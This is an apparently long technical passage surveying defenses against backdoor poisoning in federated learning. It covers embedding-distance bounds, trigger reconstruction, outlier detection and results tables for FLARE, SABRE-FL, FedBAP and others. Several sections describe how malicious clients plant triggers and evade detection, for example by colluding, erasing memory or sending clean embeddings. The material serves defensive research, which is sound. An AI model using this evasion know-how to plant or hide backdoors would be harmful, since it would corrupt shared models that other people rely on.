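The trigger changes the embedding by $\delta = h(x \oplus g) - h(x)$. The constants $b_c$ cancel, so the target class catches up with the source class only if

$$(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}}) \cdot \delta \ \ge\ m$$

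A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and therefore

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \ \ge\ \frac{m}{\lVert v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}} \rVert}$$

With a margin of 4, the embedding must move by at least 2 when the weight difference has length 2, and by at least 0.5 when the length is 8. These minimum distances are enough only if the embedding moves exactly in the direction of the weight difference. At an angle of 60 degrees to that direction, it would have to move twice as far.

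The bound extends from single inputs to the embedding distance $D$. In general, movements in opposite directions can cancel in a mean, but here they cannot cancel completely. If every triggered stop sign becomes a speed limit, each one has to cross the same boundary from the same side. Averaging the inequality for $m$ over all the signs gives

$$D = \lVert \mu_T - \mu_C \rVert \ \ge\ \frac{\bar m}{\lVert v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}} \rVert}$$

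where $\bar m$ is the average margin of the clean signs. *DeepFool* does not take this step, but it needs nothing beyond the linearity of the last layer. A server could calculate the right-hand side for every pair of classes from a local model and a few clean inputs, without knowing the trigger. That would tell it how far a fully successful backdoor has to move the mean, though not whether there is one.

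We can check the bound on the four stop signs from the earlier example, whose mean embedding moved from (3,0) to (0,3). Let the weight vectors be (1,0) for "stop" and (0,1) for "speed limit", with both constants zero. The clean signs have margins of 2, 4, 2 and 4, so $\bar m = 3$. The weight difference has length $\sqrt 2$, so the bound is $3/\sqrt 2 \approx 2.12$. The actual distance is $3\sqrt 2 \approx 4.24$, twice the bound.

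The excess comes from confidence. If the target class leads by $\bar a$ on average once the sticker is on, the mean has to cover the old margin and the new lead together:

$$D \ \ge\ \frac{\bar m + \bar a}{\lVert v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}} \rVert}$$

In the example $\bar a$ is also 3, and the formula gives 4.24. In ordinary training, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, long after the class has changed. To give the target class a probability of 95% against a single rival, the lead must be $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. With a margin of 4 and a weight difference of length 2, this lead raises the minimum from 2 to about 3.5. The formula also covers attacks that sometimes fail. A triggered sign that is still classified as a stop sign contributes a negative lead, so $D$ can be smaller when the success rate is below 100%.

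Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) observed this excess in a real network in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with a sticker backdoor, calculated $\mu_T - \mu_C$, and moved the embeddings of 100 clean images in that direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the full shift, and to almost 100% after all of it, so most images didn't need the last 40%. The shift raised the target class's score a lot and the other scores little, as one would expect if it roughly follows the target's weight vector. This was one network and one simple attack, with 10% of the training images poisoned. Nothing in the training discouraged a large shift, so an attacker who wants to stay closer to the minimum has room to do so.

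### Where the bound stops

The bound sets a minimum distance to the source class but none to the target class, and latent separability is about the distance to the target class. Triggered stop signs could land exactly on the mean embedding of real speed-limit signs without violating the bound, and the defenses from 2018 would then have little to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such a case. The researchers hid 100 poisoned images among 800 and used spectral signatures to flag 135 suspects. For most pairs of classes, the method caught none of the 100, which the researchers attribute to the lack of separation between the poisoned images and the target class.

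The minimum also shrinks as the last layer's weights grow, so no fixed threshold works. Dividing $D$ by the spread $s$ solves this if the weights grew only to offset smaller embeddings, a rescaling that *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) describes. But a malicious client can instead give the target class a large weight on one entry of the embedding that clean inputs hardly use. A small change in that entry is then enough to switch the class, and dividing by $s$ does not reveal it because the clean embeddings keep their scale.

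In a network trained until its embeddings cluster tightly around the class means, a state known as neural collapse, a trigger must move the mean by at least half the distance from source to target. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the weight vectors in this state line up with the class means and the network picks the class with the nearest mean, which puts the boundary between two classes halfway between their means. In the stop-sign example, half the distance would be 2.30, close to the 2.12 calculated from the weights. But the same paper found that backdoors disturb this pattern. On a set of German traffic signs with 20% of the data poisoned, the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule on about 17% of the training images, while a clean network almost never did. Half the distance between classes is therefore only a rough guide,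 and perhaps a poor one for the local models of clients that have trained for just a few passes.

The formula for the minimum change does not apply directly to earlier layers, because several nonlinear steps still separate the embedding from the scores. One would have to replace the length of the weight difference with a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the later layers can change the gap between the scores. This rate can be very high, which makes the minimum very small. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) reports that the channels a trigger activates tend to be unusually sensitive to their input, so an attacker can exploit the paths that amplify a small early change. In the image itself, the change may be as small as a single pixel.

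Mixing source classes can remove the minimum. Suppose the embedding is a single number $h$, and the scores of three classes are $-h$ for A, $h$ for B and 1 for the target. Clean inputs have $h = -3$ if they are from A and $h = 3$ if they are from B, and the trigger moves them all to $h = 0$. The attack succeeds every time, and each class moves by 3, which exceeds its minimum of 2. But if there are equally many inputs from A and B, the overall mean is 0 both before and after, so $D = 0$. This is another reason to measure each source class separately.

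A backdoor that always works must shift the embedding by at least the minimum size, but a shift of that size does not prove that there is a backdoor. The embedding can move any distance at right angles to the weight difference without affecting the choice between the two classes. A model with no backdoor that misclassifies a damaged stop sign as a speed limit sign also satisfies the same inequality, because the derivation does not assume an attacker. Clean data can look suspicious under older methods too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering gave many sets of purely clean images higher separation scores than sets that included triggered ones.

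## How can the distance be measured when the trigger is unknown?

The embedding distance compares two means, $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$. A server can estimate $\mu_C$ from a few clean stop signs, but it needs the trigger to estimate $\mu_T$. If the server guesses a blue circle when the attacker used a yellow square, a backdoored model may respond to the circle much as an honest model would, which keeps the distance small. FLARE avoids the problem by comparing models on clean inputs alone. Other defenses use substitutes for the triggered inputs, or measure the distance where the real triggered inputs are.

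### Simulated triggers

A server can make triggers of its own and learn what they typically do to embeddings. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, tried this in federated prompt learning, which builds on OpenAI's model CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned images. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". In federated prompt learning, the clients leave both encoders frozen. They train only a few vectors (four in these experiments) that replace the words around the class name. If $h(x)$ is the image embedding and $u_c(V)$ is the text embedding of class $c$ with the learned vectors $V$, the model picks the class

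$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\ \cos\big(h(x),\, u_c(V)\big)$$

A malicious client adds faint noise to some of its images and labels them as the target class. It trains the noise together with the prompt vectors, so that the noise pushes image embeddings toward the text embedding of the target class. Each malicious client learns its own noise pattern.

The defense assumes that such a trigger $g$ always moves an embedding by more than some margin $\gamma$:

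$$\lVert h(x \oplus g) - h(x) \rVert > \gamma$$

Before training starts, the server takes Caltech-101, a public set of photos in 101 object categories, and adds noise triggers to some of them. It runs all the photos through the frozen image encoder and trains a small network $q$ to output 1 for the embeddings of triggered photos and 0 for those of clean ones. In each round, client $k$ submits the embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_{n_k}$ of its images along with its prompt vectors. The client's score is the share of these embeddings that the detector flags:

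$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} q(h_j)$$

The server assumes that $m$ clients are malicious, so it excludes the $m$ clients with the highest scores and averages the prompt vectors of the rest.

The detector doesn't have to be very accurate, because the score averages over many embeddings. On datasets it had not seen in training, it was right more than 90% of the time. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on both triggered and clean images, and a malicious client has put a trigger on 20 of its 50 images. The detector will flag about 18 of the triggered images and 3 of the clean ones, for a score of 0.42. An honest client will score about 0.10.

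With 25% of the clients malicious, Khan and colleagues measured these shares of triggered test images that the global model assigned to the target class:

| Dataset | No defense | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Food101 | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The attack success rate includes images that already belong to the target class, so 1.1% on Flowers, which has 102 classes, is about what a model without a backdoor would score. FLAME, which uses only the updates, came fairly close on every dataset except Aircraft.

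The kind of photo used to train the detector seems to matter little. When the researchers trained it on Flowers instead of Caltech-101, the backdoor still succeeded on only 0.2% of triggered images from Aircraft and 4.7% from DTD. The kind of trigger may matter more. Every attack in the tests used learned noise, made by the same method as the detector's training examples. The researchers varied the noise's strength (at double strength, 17.2% of triggered Aircraft images were classified as the target class), but they did not test a sticker or a warp as the trigger.

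The frozen encoder also limits what the detector can recognize. All clients share that encoder, so $h(x \oplus g)$ is the same vector for honest and malicious clients, both before and after the attack, and the change $\Delta D_k$ is zero for every client. The backdoor is in the prompt vectors, on the text side, which the detector never examines, so it can recognize altered images but not an altered model. In ordinary federated learning the encoder changes every round, and a detector trained on earlier embeddings might not recognize later ones.

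Nothing ensures that the embeddings a client submits come from the images it used to train its prompt vectors. A malicious client could train on triggered images, send the embeddings of clean ones, and receive the score of an honest client. The experiments include no such client. Requiring clients to share embeddings of private images also raises a privacy question.

The margin assumption is too weak for the method, which needs the triggered and clean embeddings to form separate sets. The margin only concerns the distance between an input's embeddings with and without the trigger, and this can be large even when the two sets coincide. The detector's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets is better evidence that the sets are separate.

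The server also has to choose $m$. If $m is too low, some attackers remain. On DTD, the backdoor's success rate rose from 11.3% with one attacker left in to 25.5% with four. Setting $m$ too high does less harm, since excluding one or two honest clients by mistake barely changed clean accuracy. But the rule always excludes $m$ clients, even in a round with no attackers.

The defense fails when clients' data differ a lot. The researchers drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how even the mixes are. With the parameter at 0.9, which gives fairly even mixes, SABRE-FL cut the backdoor's success rate on Aircraft from 86.7% to 0.1%. At 0.3 it cut the rate only from 86.7% to 83.9%, and at 0.1 the rate was higher with the defense (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). One possible reason is that the detector raises more false alarms on some classes than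 on others. An honest client that holds mostly those classes would then rank as more suspicious than an attacker.

### Reconstructed triggers

If a model already contains a backdoor, it may be possible to recover the trigger from the model itself. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, have the clients do this. They describe a trigger by a mask $M$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a pattern $P$. Applying the trigger to image $x$ gives

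$$A(x) = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot P$$

For every possible target class $y$, each client searches for the smallest mask that works:

$$\min_{M,\,P}\ L\big(f(A(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards a trigger that makes the model $f$ output $y$, and the second penalizes every pixel that the mask covers. The idea comes from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defense for centralized training. To make a clean model classify any traffic sign as a "speed limit", a trigger has to change a large part of the image. If the model has a sticker backdoor, a patch the size of the sticker is enough, so an unusually small mask indicates the target class. Each client keeps its smallest mask that succeeds at least 90% of the time. The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels whose average is at least 0.5.

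Embeddings come in at the next step. With the mask fixed, each client looks for the pattern that minimizes the cosine similarity between the penultimate-layer embeddings of its images with and without the trigger. In other words, it maximizes a version of the paired distance. Yan and colleagues justify this with an inequality they take from FLARE,

$$\lVert p(x_1) - p(x_2) \rVert \ \le\ \lVert W \rVert\, \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert$$

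where $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and $W$ is the matrix of last-layer weights. They conclude that a large shift in the embedding produces a large change in the output. The inequality doesn't support this. It sets an upper limit on the change in the output, so a small shift guarantees a small change, but a large shift need not change the answer.

FedBAP uses the reconstructed trigger to train the model and does not use the resulting distance to flag clients. The clients apply the trigger to their own images and train on these images with the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore whatever appears in the trigger's region. As the model adapts, the server increases the weight of this training to maintain its effect.

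In tests on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious and the defense started at round 100 of 200. Over the last 20 rounds, a sticker attack succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 97.9% without a defense. The A3FL attack, which adapts its trigger to changes in the global model, succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 100% without a defense. Clean accuracy in the sticker test rose from 85.8% to 90.0%. The clients made ten passes over their data in each round on top of the usual two, so extra training may account for some of that gain.

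The ablation tests show that the defense depends little on embeddings, and that nearly all of its effect comes from knowing where the trigger sits and training hard against that region. The sticker attack still succeeded only 2.3% of the time when the researchers kept the mask but filled it with a random pattern. It succeeded 97.3% of the time when they kept the embedding-based pattern but stopped adjusting the weight of the training.

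A server could still compute the embedding distance $D$ with a reconstructed trigger. It should use the pattern from the first search, which looks for whatever the model treats as the target class. The second search looks for a pattern that makes the distance large, and it would probably find one even in a model with no backdoor.

Reconstruction also has limits. The penalty on the mask favors compact triggers, such as the 5-by-5-pixel patch in these experiments, over noise or warping that covers the whole image. The clients run the search only once, on the global model at the starting round, so they cannot find a trigger that an attacker introduces later. Malicious clients also contribute masks, and if 40% of the clients sent empty ones, a pixel would be kept only if the honest clients' average for it was at least 0.83.

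### Stand-in inputs

Li and Dai's *BackdoorIndicator* does not need the trigger, because it exploits a similarity between triggered images and other outliers. A stop sign with a sticker is an outlier among the images labeled "speed limit", and so is a photo of a whale with that label.

The researchers started from an experiment on two backdoors with the same target class. After they stopped training on the first backdoor, it faded within a few thousand steps, but it survived if they then trained on the second, even though the triggers had nothing in common. Their explanation is that ordinary training gradually erases the link between odd inputs and the target class, while training on any backdoor with that target renews it. They caution that they tested only one pair of backdoors and that the effect still lacks a theory.

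The defense uses this effect to test each client's update. Before each round, the server takes 800 images from outside the training distribution. For a model that learns CIFAR-10, these can come from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The server assigns them random CIFAR-10 labels and trains the global model to reproduce those labels, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. It then sends the model to the clients as usual. An honest client's training should make the model forget the random labels, while a malicious client's training should preserve the ones that match its target class. When the clients return their models, the server measures the share of labels each model still reproduces for each class. If the highest share exceeds 95%, the server rejects the update, and that class is the suspected target.

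Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using running averages of their mean and variance. These averages drift during local training, and the drift can be mistaken for forgetting, so the server must restore the averages from its own training before it runs the check.

Li and Dai tested the method on CIFAR-10 with strongly non-IID data and one attacker among the ten clients in every round. For a sticker backdoor that began at round 1,200 and continued for 250 rounds, they report:

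| Defense | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 78.3% |
| FLAME | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

FLAME made matters worse because it rejected mostly honest updates. Removing 44% of the nine honest updates raises the attacker's share of the average from one tenth to about one sixth.

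Detection was weaker early in training and against subtler attacks. The lowest detection rate was 16.8%, against Chameleon, which adjusts the distances between triggered and clean embeddings during training. In that test, the trigger was striped walls in the background of car photos, and the attack started at round 400. Its success rate was only 20.6% even without a defense.

The server needs no trigger, no clean training data and no embeddings from clients. Even images of random noise worked as stand-ins, although the server then rejected 41.3% of honest updates, compared with 22.4% for CIFAR-100 images. The method tests whether a model retains something it learned earlier and infers a backdoor from that, rather than measuring a distance. This inference assumes that triggered inputs remain outliers with respect to the target class, which is close to assuming latent separability. An attacker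 can weaken that assumption by bringing the embeddings of triggered inputs close to those of real speed-limit signs.

An attacker can also target the memory. Li and Dai had a malicious client train first on clean data, to erase the random labels, and then on the backdoor. Detection fell to 53.0%, and the attack succeeded 39.1% of the time. Clipping the updates limits how much a client can erase. With clipping, detection rose to 75.3% and the attack's success rate fell to 9.9%.

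FedBAP reports much less favorable results for BackdoorIndicator. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 30% of clients malicious, a sticker attack succeeded against it 50.4% of the time and the A3FL attack 99.9% of the time. Li and Dai had detected more than 93% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 even when 60% of clients were malicious. Tuning may explain the disagreement. The threshold depends on the task (95% for CIFAR-10 but 85% for CIFAR-100), and FedBAP does not report which threshold or stand-in images it used. A server defending a new task would also have to choose these without knowing which choices are right.

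A backdoor can also succeed despite a high detection rate. In one of Li and Dai's settings, with more evenly distributed data and a higher learning rate for the attacker, the server rejected 89.6% of malicious updates. The backdoor still reached a 56.2% success rate because the attacker tried in every round and about one in ten malicious updates got through.

### Measuring on the clients

The real triggered inputs are in the malicious clients' training data. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind FLARE) measure them there in their defense for continual federated learning. The server looks for outliers among the clients' average embeddings of the suspected target class.

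In the stop-sign example, clean speed-limit signs have a mean embedding of (0,3.5) and stickered stop signs have a mean of (0,3). If half of a malicious client's "speed limit" images are stickered stop signs, the server would see an average of about (0,3.25) from that client, 0.25 from the honest value. If single speed-limit signs have a spread of 1, the averages of honest clients with ten signs each have a spread of 0.32, which would hide the attacker. With 100 signs each, the spread is 0.10. Averaging can therefore expose a shift too small to see in single images, as long as the clients' signs come from the same population.

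Wang and colleagues proved how large the separation has to be. They assume that clean and poisoned embeddings both follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_C$ and $\mu_P$, and they measure the separation by the Mahalanobis distance. The filter works if

$$\lVert \Sigma_C^{-1/2} (\mu_P - \mu_C) \rVert \ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi}$$

where $\Sigma_C$ is the covariance of the clean embeddings, $\varepsilon$ is the share of malicious clients, and $\xi$ (below 1) limits the variance of the poisoned embeddings relative to the clean ones. The malicious share among the remaining clients then falls from $\varepsilon$ to a constant times $\varepsilon^r$, and a larger exponent $r$ requires a larger $c$. With $r = 3$, for example, a share of 15% becomes 0.34% times the constant. Rarer attackers must stand out more, but not by much. If we ignore $\xi$, going from 15% to 1.5% raises the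 required distance by about half. The theorem does not give the values of the constants, so a server cannot use it to set a threshold.

Because a small share still gets through, the server also needs the second, early-stopped model. The server accepts the answer of the first model, which it trains on every client's updates, unless that answer is the target class, in which case the second model decides. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 45% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded 5.0% of the time, compared with at least 98.8% under each of the other defenses tested. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the corresponding figures were 18.7% and at least 88.9%.

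If the server doesn't know the target class, it can build a filter for each class and then act on the classes where the suspected outliers lie farthest from the rest. In 20 repetitions on EMNIST with 30% malicious clients, this always found the right class when the server could rule out at least one of the ten classes, but sometimes failed when the server had no information about the target.

What the clients average matters more. The researchers also kept EMNIST's original, uneven division among clients, with 15% of them malicious:

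| What each client sends | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Every embedding with the target label | 1.1% |
| The average of those embeddings | 3.1% |
| The average over all its images | 57.2% |

The average embedding over all of a client's images mostly reflects which characters the client holds, and these differences between clients mask the effect of the poison. Sending each embedding separately works best but reveals the most about the client's data.

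All of this requires malicious clients to report honestly, which trusted hardware might enforce. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) runs the entire filter in such hardware on each client, and the server receives no embeddings. The filter runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor where the device's owner cannot alter the program.

The program goes through the client's images one label at a time. It first adds a harmless mark of its own to every image, to give them a common baseline. It then reduces the images to a few numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most, and fits two normal distributions to the result. The larger cluster counts as clean and the smaller one as suspicious. To avoid splitting clean data, the program accepts the clusters only if their silhouette score is above 0.9.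 For each image, this score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the other one. A score of 0.9 means that an image lies ten times closer to its own cluster. The program deletes the suspicious images and removes the harmless mark from the rest. Among the remaining images it picks those closest to the deleted group and blurs the region where the trigger probably sits.

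FL-PBM resembles activation clustering, but Wehbi and colleagues calculate the principal components from the images instead of a model's embeddings. Chen and colleagues had found clustering far less accurate on raw pixels than on embeddings. FL-PBM nevertheless did well on German and Belgian traffic signs with 30% of the participating clients malicious. The attacks usually succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defense, but FL-PBM brought their final success rate down to about 5% or less, with clean accuracy between roughly 86% and 97%. The trigger probably helped, because it was a half-transparent triangle in the corner of the image. It changes the same few pixels in much the same way every time, and PCA is good at finding such a pattern. A warp that changes each image differently would be harder to find in pixels, even if a trained network represented it clearly.

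The rule that the larger cluster is clean can also fail. Some clients in the non-IID tests held between 100 and 200 images per class, and the attacker poisoned up to 70% of the source class. A client with 200 stop signs and 100 speed-limit signs could relabel 140 of the stop signs as speed-limit signs. These would outnumber the real speed-limit signs, so the program would delete the real ones.

The protected environment has to cover training as well as the filter, because otherwise a malicious client can ignore the cleaned data. Once training runs inside it, the attacker can no longer edit the weights, and the program could just as well compute embeddings from the current model and cluster those.

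### When the server receives embeddings anyway

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same records. A bank may have a company's payments, while an invoicing agency has its bills. Each party runs its own part of the model and sends the server an embedding of every record. The server, which holds the labels, joins the embeddings and computes the prediction. It receives the embeddings of the poisoned records along with the rest, but it isn't told which records are poisoned and cannot inspect the parties' models.

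A malicious party cannot change labels in this setting, but it can send any vector. In one attack, it replaces the embeddings of some target-class records with a fixed vector, sometimes adding a little noise. The server's part of the model learns to link that vector to the target class. Later, the party sends the same vector for any record it wants the model to misclassify.

*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) looks for such copies. Within each batch, the server compares the embeddings that one party sent for records with the same label, and groups those less than 0.001 apart. It then assigns random labels to the largest group. A small distance is suspicious because real records, unlike copies, differ from one another. The filter measures the spread within the poisoned group, not the distance between poisoned and clean embeddings.

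A second filter uses the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits a record. Late in training, a backdoored model fits poisoned records unusually well. At epoch 85 of 100, the server therefore starts a fresh copy of its part of the model and trains it on the 15% of records in each batch with the highest loss, which are probably clean. It then scores every record by

$$\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{\lvert L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}} \rvert}$$

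where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the record's losses under the original and the fresh model. A poisoned record has a low score because only the original model fits it. The server gradually trains the fresh model on more of the high-scoring records. In the last epochs, it shuffles the labels of the lowest-scoring 10% and trains on those too, to break any remaining link between trigger and target.

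The researchers tested FILTER on CIFAR-10 with two parties, each holding half of every image, and with 3% of the data poisoned. They also ran it without the embedding filter:

| What the attacker does | No defense | Both filters | Loss filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the whole embedding | 94.0% | 0.2% | 84.9% |
| Replaces some of its entries | 88.7% | 17.4% | 12.7% |
| Adds a trigger to it (VILLAIN) | 91.0% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
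| Puts a trigger in the input (BadVFL) | 72.1% | 28.5% | 30.5% |

The embedding filter was decisive against the first attack but made little difference against the others. When an attacker changes only part of an embedding, the rest still varies naturally between records, so no two vectors are nearly identical. Loosening the threshold is not an easy fix, because when Hu and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.1, clean accuracy under the attack that replaces some entries fell from 71.4% to 65.2%, presumably because the filter began to relabel clean records.

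They also plotted the embeddings from a batch under the VILLAIN attack. The poisoned embeddings lay close to clean ones with the same label, so the researchers concluded that a server could hardly distinguish the two using embeddings alone.

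## Can clean inputs alone reveal a poisoned update?

The embedding distance $D$ compares two sets of inputs, with and without the trigger, in one model. A server that doesn't know the trigger can instead feed one set of clean inputs through every client's model and compare the results. If $h_k(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$ in client $k$'s local model, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is the probe set (the few inputs the server keeps for this purpose), each client yields a set

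$$R_k = \{h_k(x_1), \dots, h_k(x_m)\}$$

and the server looks for clients whose sets are unusual.

This quantity is different from $D$, and neither determines the other. In the earlier invented example, the attacker strengthened the connection from a unit that responds only to yellow squares, which shifts the embeddings of stickered signs by 5. The unit outputs 0 on clean signs, so their embeddings are exactly what honest training would have produced, and no probe set of clean signs can expose the attacker.

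Most attackers, however, train on a mix of clean and triggered images rather than editing single weights, and this training adjusts weights that both kinds of image use. A stop sign with a sticker still looks mostly like a stop sign, so training a model to label it a speed-limit sign may also move the embeddings of clean stop signs toward those of speed-limit signs. *EmInspector* reports such a side effect on CIFAR-10, where a backdoor brought the target class closer to the other classes in embedding space. The effect first grew and then shrank as training continued, presumably because the model learned to rely on the trigger itself. Defenses that use only clean inputs therefore depend on a side effect that the attack does not strictly need.

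### FLARE: votes from the nearest neighbors

Wang and colleagues published FLARE in 2022 and an extended journal version in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the server trains the initial global model on its probe set, which in the experiments was ten clean records from one class. This makes it likelier that honest clients' models will embed those records alike.
2. In each round, the server runs the records through every local model and keeps the penultimate-layer embeddings.
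3. For each pair of clients, it calculates the MMD between $R_i$ and $R_j$ with a Gaussian kernel.
4. For each client, it selects the half of the clients that are closest by MMD. The count $c_i$ is the number of times that client $i$ appears in the others' selections.
5. It converts the counts into trust scores that add up to 1, with $\tau = 1$ in the experiments:

$$S_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/\tau}}$$

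6. It adds the updates to the global model, weighted by trust: $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i S_i\, \Delta^i$.

With ten clients each voting for five others, there are 50 votes. If an attacker gets none and the nine honest clients share them equally, the attacker's weight is about 0.04%, compared with 10% in a plain average. The exponential also heavily penalizes honest clients with unusual data. A client with four votes gets only 1/55 of the weight of a client with eight.

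Colluding attackers could exploit a simpler rule in which the server trusts the clients with the lowest average MMD. Suppose four of ten clients send identical malicious models, honest models lie 0.5 apart, and every malicious model lies 1 from every honest one. The attackers' average distance to the other clients is 0.67 and the honest clients' is 0.72, so the server would trust the attackers more. Under voting, each attacker gets three votes from its accomplices and none from honest clients, because each honest client is closer to the five other honest clients. The honest clients average 6.3 votes, and the four attackers together receive about 2% of the weight.

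Wang and colleagues support the method with two propositions. The first concerns the last layer. If we leave out the constants $b_c$, the model prefers class $k$ to class $l$ exactly when

$$\lVert h - v_l \rVert^2 - \lVert h - v_k \rVert^2 > \lVert v_l \rVert^2 - \lVert v_k \rVert^2$$

Expanding the squares turns this into $v_k \cdot h > v_l \cdot h$, the usual comparison of scores. The squared form treats each weight vector as a template for its class and suggests that embeddings of one class gather around their template. The other proposition is the inequality that FedBAP borrows, which bounds the change in the class probabilities by a constant times the change in the embedding. From this and the similarity of the clients' last layers, they infer that honest models that give similar answers should have similar embeddings.

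This is the same error as in FedBAP, because similar answers do not guarantee similar embeddings. Neither proposition implies that a poisoned model will embed clean inputs differently, so the case for FLARE is empirical. One plot shows how nine honest models and one malicious model embedded the same three images of colon tissue. For each image, the malicious model's embedding lay clearly apart from the honest ones.

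The main tests used ten clients, one of them malicious, with evenly divided data and 20 rounds of training. The trigger was a natural feature of the image, such as stripes on clothing. The attacker penalized the distance between its update and the honest average, in one version designed to defeat Krum and in another designed to defeat the coordinate-wise median. Wang and colleagues also ran FLTrust, in which the server trains an update of its own and trusts clients whose updates point the same way. These are the attack success rates:

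| Attack designed against | Dataset | Plain average | Krum | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Fashion-MNIST | 8.3% | 98.3% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Krum | CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Krum | Colon tissue | 41.6% | 86.7% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Median | Fashion-MNIST | 58.3% | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 96.7% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Median | Colon tissue | 91.7% | 51.6% | 7.2% | 0% |

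Clean accuracy with FLARE was at most 3.2 percentage points lower than with plain averaging. The attack success rates of 0% are less precise than they look. All the rates for plain averaging and Krum are multiples of 1/60, and three runs of 20 rounds make 60 rounds, so each rate may be the share of rounds in which the attack worked on a single image. That would be enough to show that FLARE helped, but not to distinguish 0% from a few percent.

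In further tests on Fashion-MNIST, seven probe records were enough. When clients held eight to ten of the ten classes, the two attacks succeeded 1.6% and 5.0% of the time. On census records, an attack worked in 12 of 20 rounds without a defense and in none with FLARE. The extra computation took 3.2 seconds per run with ten clients and rose to 28.3 seconds with 50, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients.

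In principle, FLARE tolerates any minority of attackers, but it began to fail when they made up about 30% of clients. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sampling. If 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, the attackers have a 3% chance of holding a majority (six or more) in any one round, and a 46% chance of doing so at least once in 20 rounds.

### Comparing relations between inputs

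FLARE can compare embeddings across clients only if each embedding dimension plays the same role in every model. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* removes this requirement by measuring the distances between inputs within each model, then comparing those distances across clients. The server runs 100 clean test inputs per class through each model and records the output vectors, which come one step after the penultimate embeddings. It then calculates the cosine distance between the output vectors for every pair of inputs. With ten classes, this gives each client a dissimilarity matrix with 499,500 distinct entries. The distance between two clients is 1 minus the correlation between their matrices' entries.

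For example, three images might have pairwise distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 in one model and 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in a second. The two sets of distances are perfectly correlated, so the distance between the models is 0. In a third model, a backdoor has moved the second image away from the first and toward the third, and the pairwise distances are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Their correlation with those in the first model is only 0.43, so the distance between these two models is 0.57. Rotating all of a model's output vectors together doesn't change their pairwise distances, so the comparison works even between clients with different network architectures.

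The server then looks for outliers with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a client's neighborhood is with how crowded its neighbors' neighborhoods are. Let $N(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbors of client $i$, where $k$ is half the number of clients, and let $r_j$ be the distance from client $j$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbor. The density around client $i$ and its outlier factor are

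$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\{r_j,\ d(i,j)\}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{\rho_j}{\rho_i}$$

A client in the middle of a dense group scores about 1, and an isolated client scores higher. The server removes clients that score above 1.5, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats this until no score is above 1.5.

The repetition matters because attackers can hide one another. Suppose there are ten clients, so $k$ is 5, and the six honest clients each have a density of 10 while the four attackers each have a density of 5. An attacker with five honest neighbors would score 2, but one whose neighbors are the other three attackers and two honest clients scores only 1.4 and escapes detection. If the server has already removed two of the other attackers because they stood out more, $k$ falls to 4, and the attacker's neighbors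 are one attacker and three honest clients. Its score is then 1.75 if the densities stay the same.

A fixed threshold still missed attackers when there were many of them or when the data were non-IID. The server therefore lowers the threshold if some of the remaining clients are unusually far from the others. It judges this against the largest average distance among honest clients in the early rounds. This assumes that nobody attacks early, which the researchers justify on the grounds that averaging tends to cancel early attacks.

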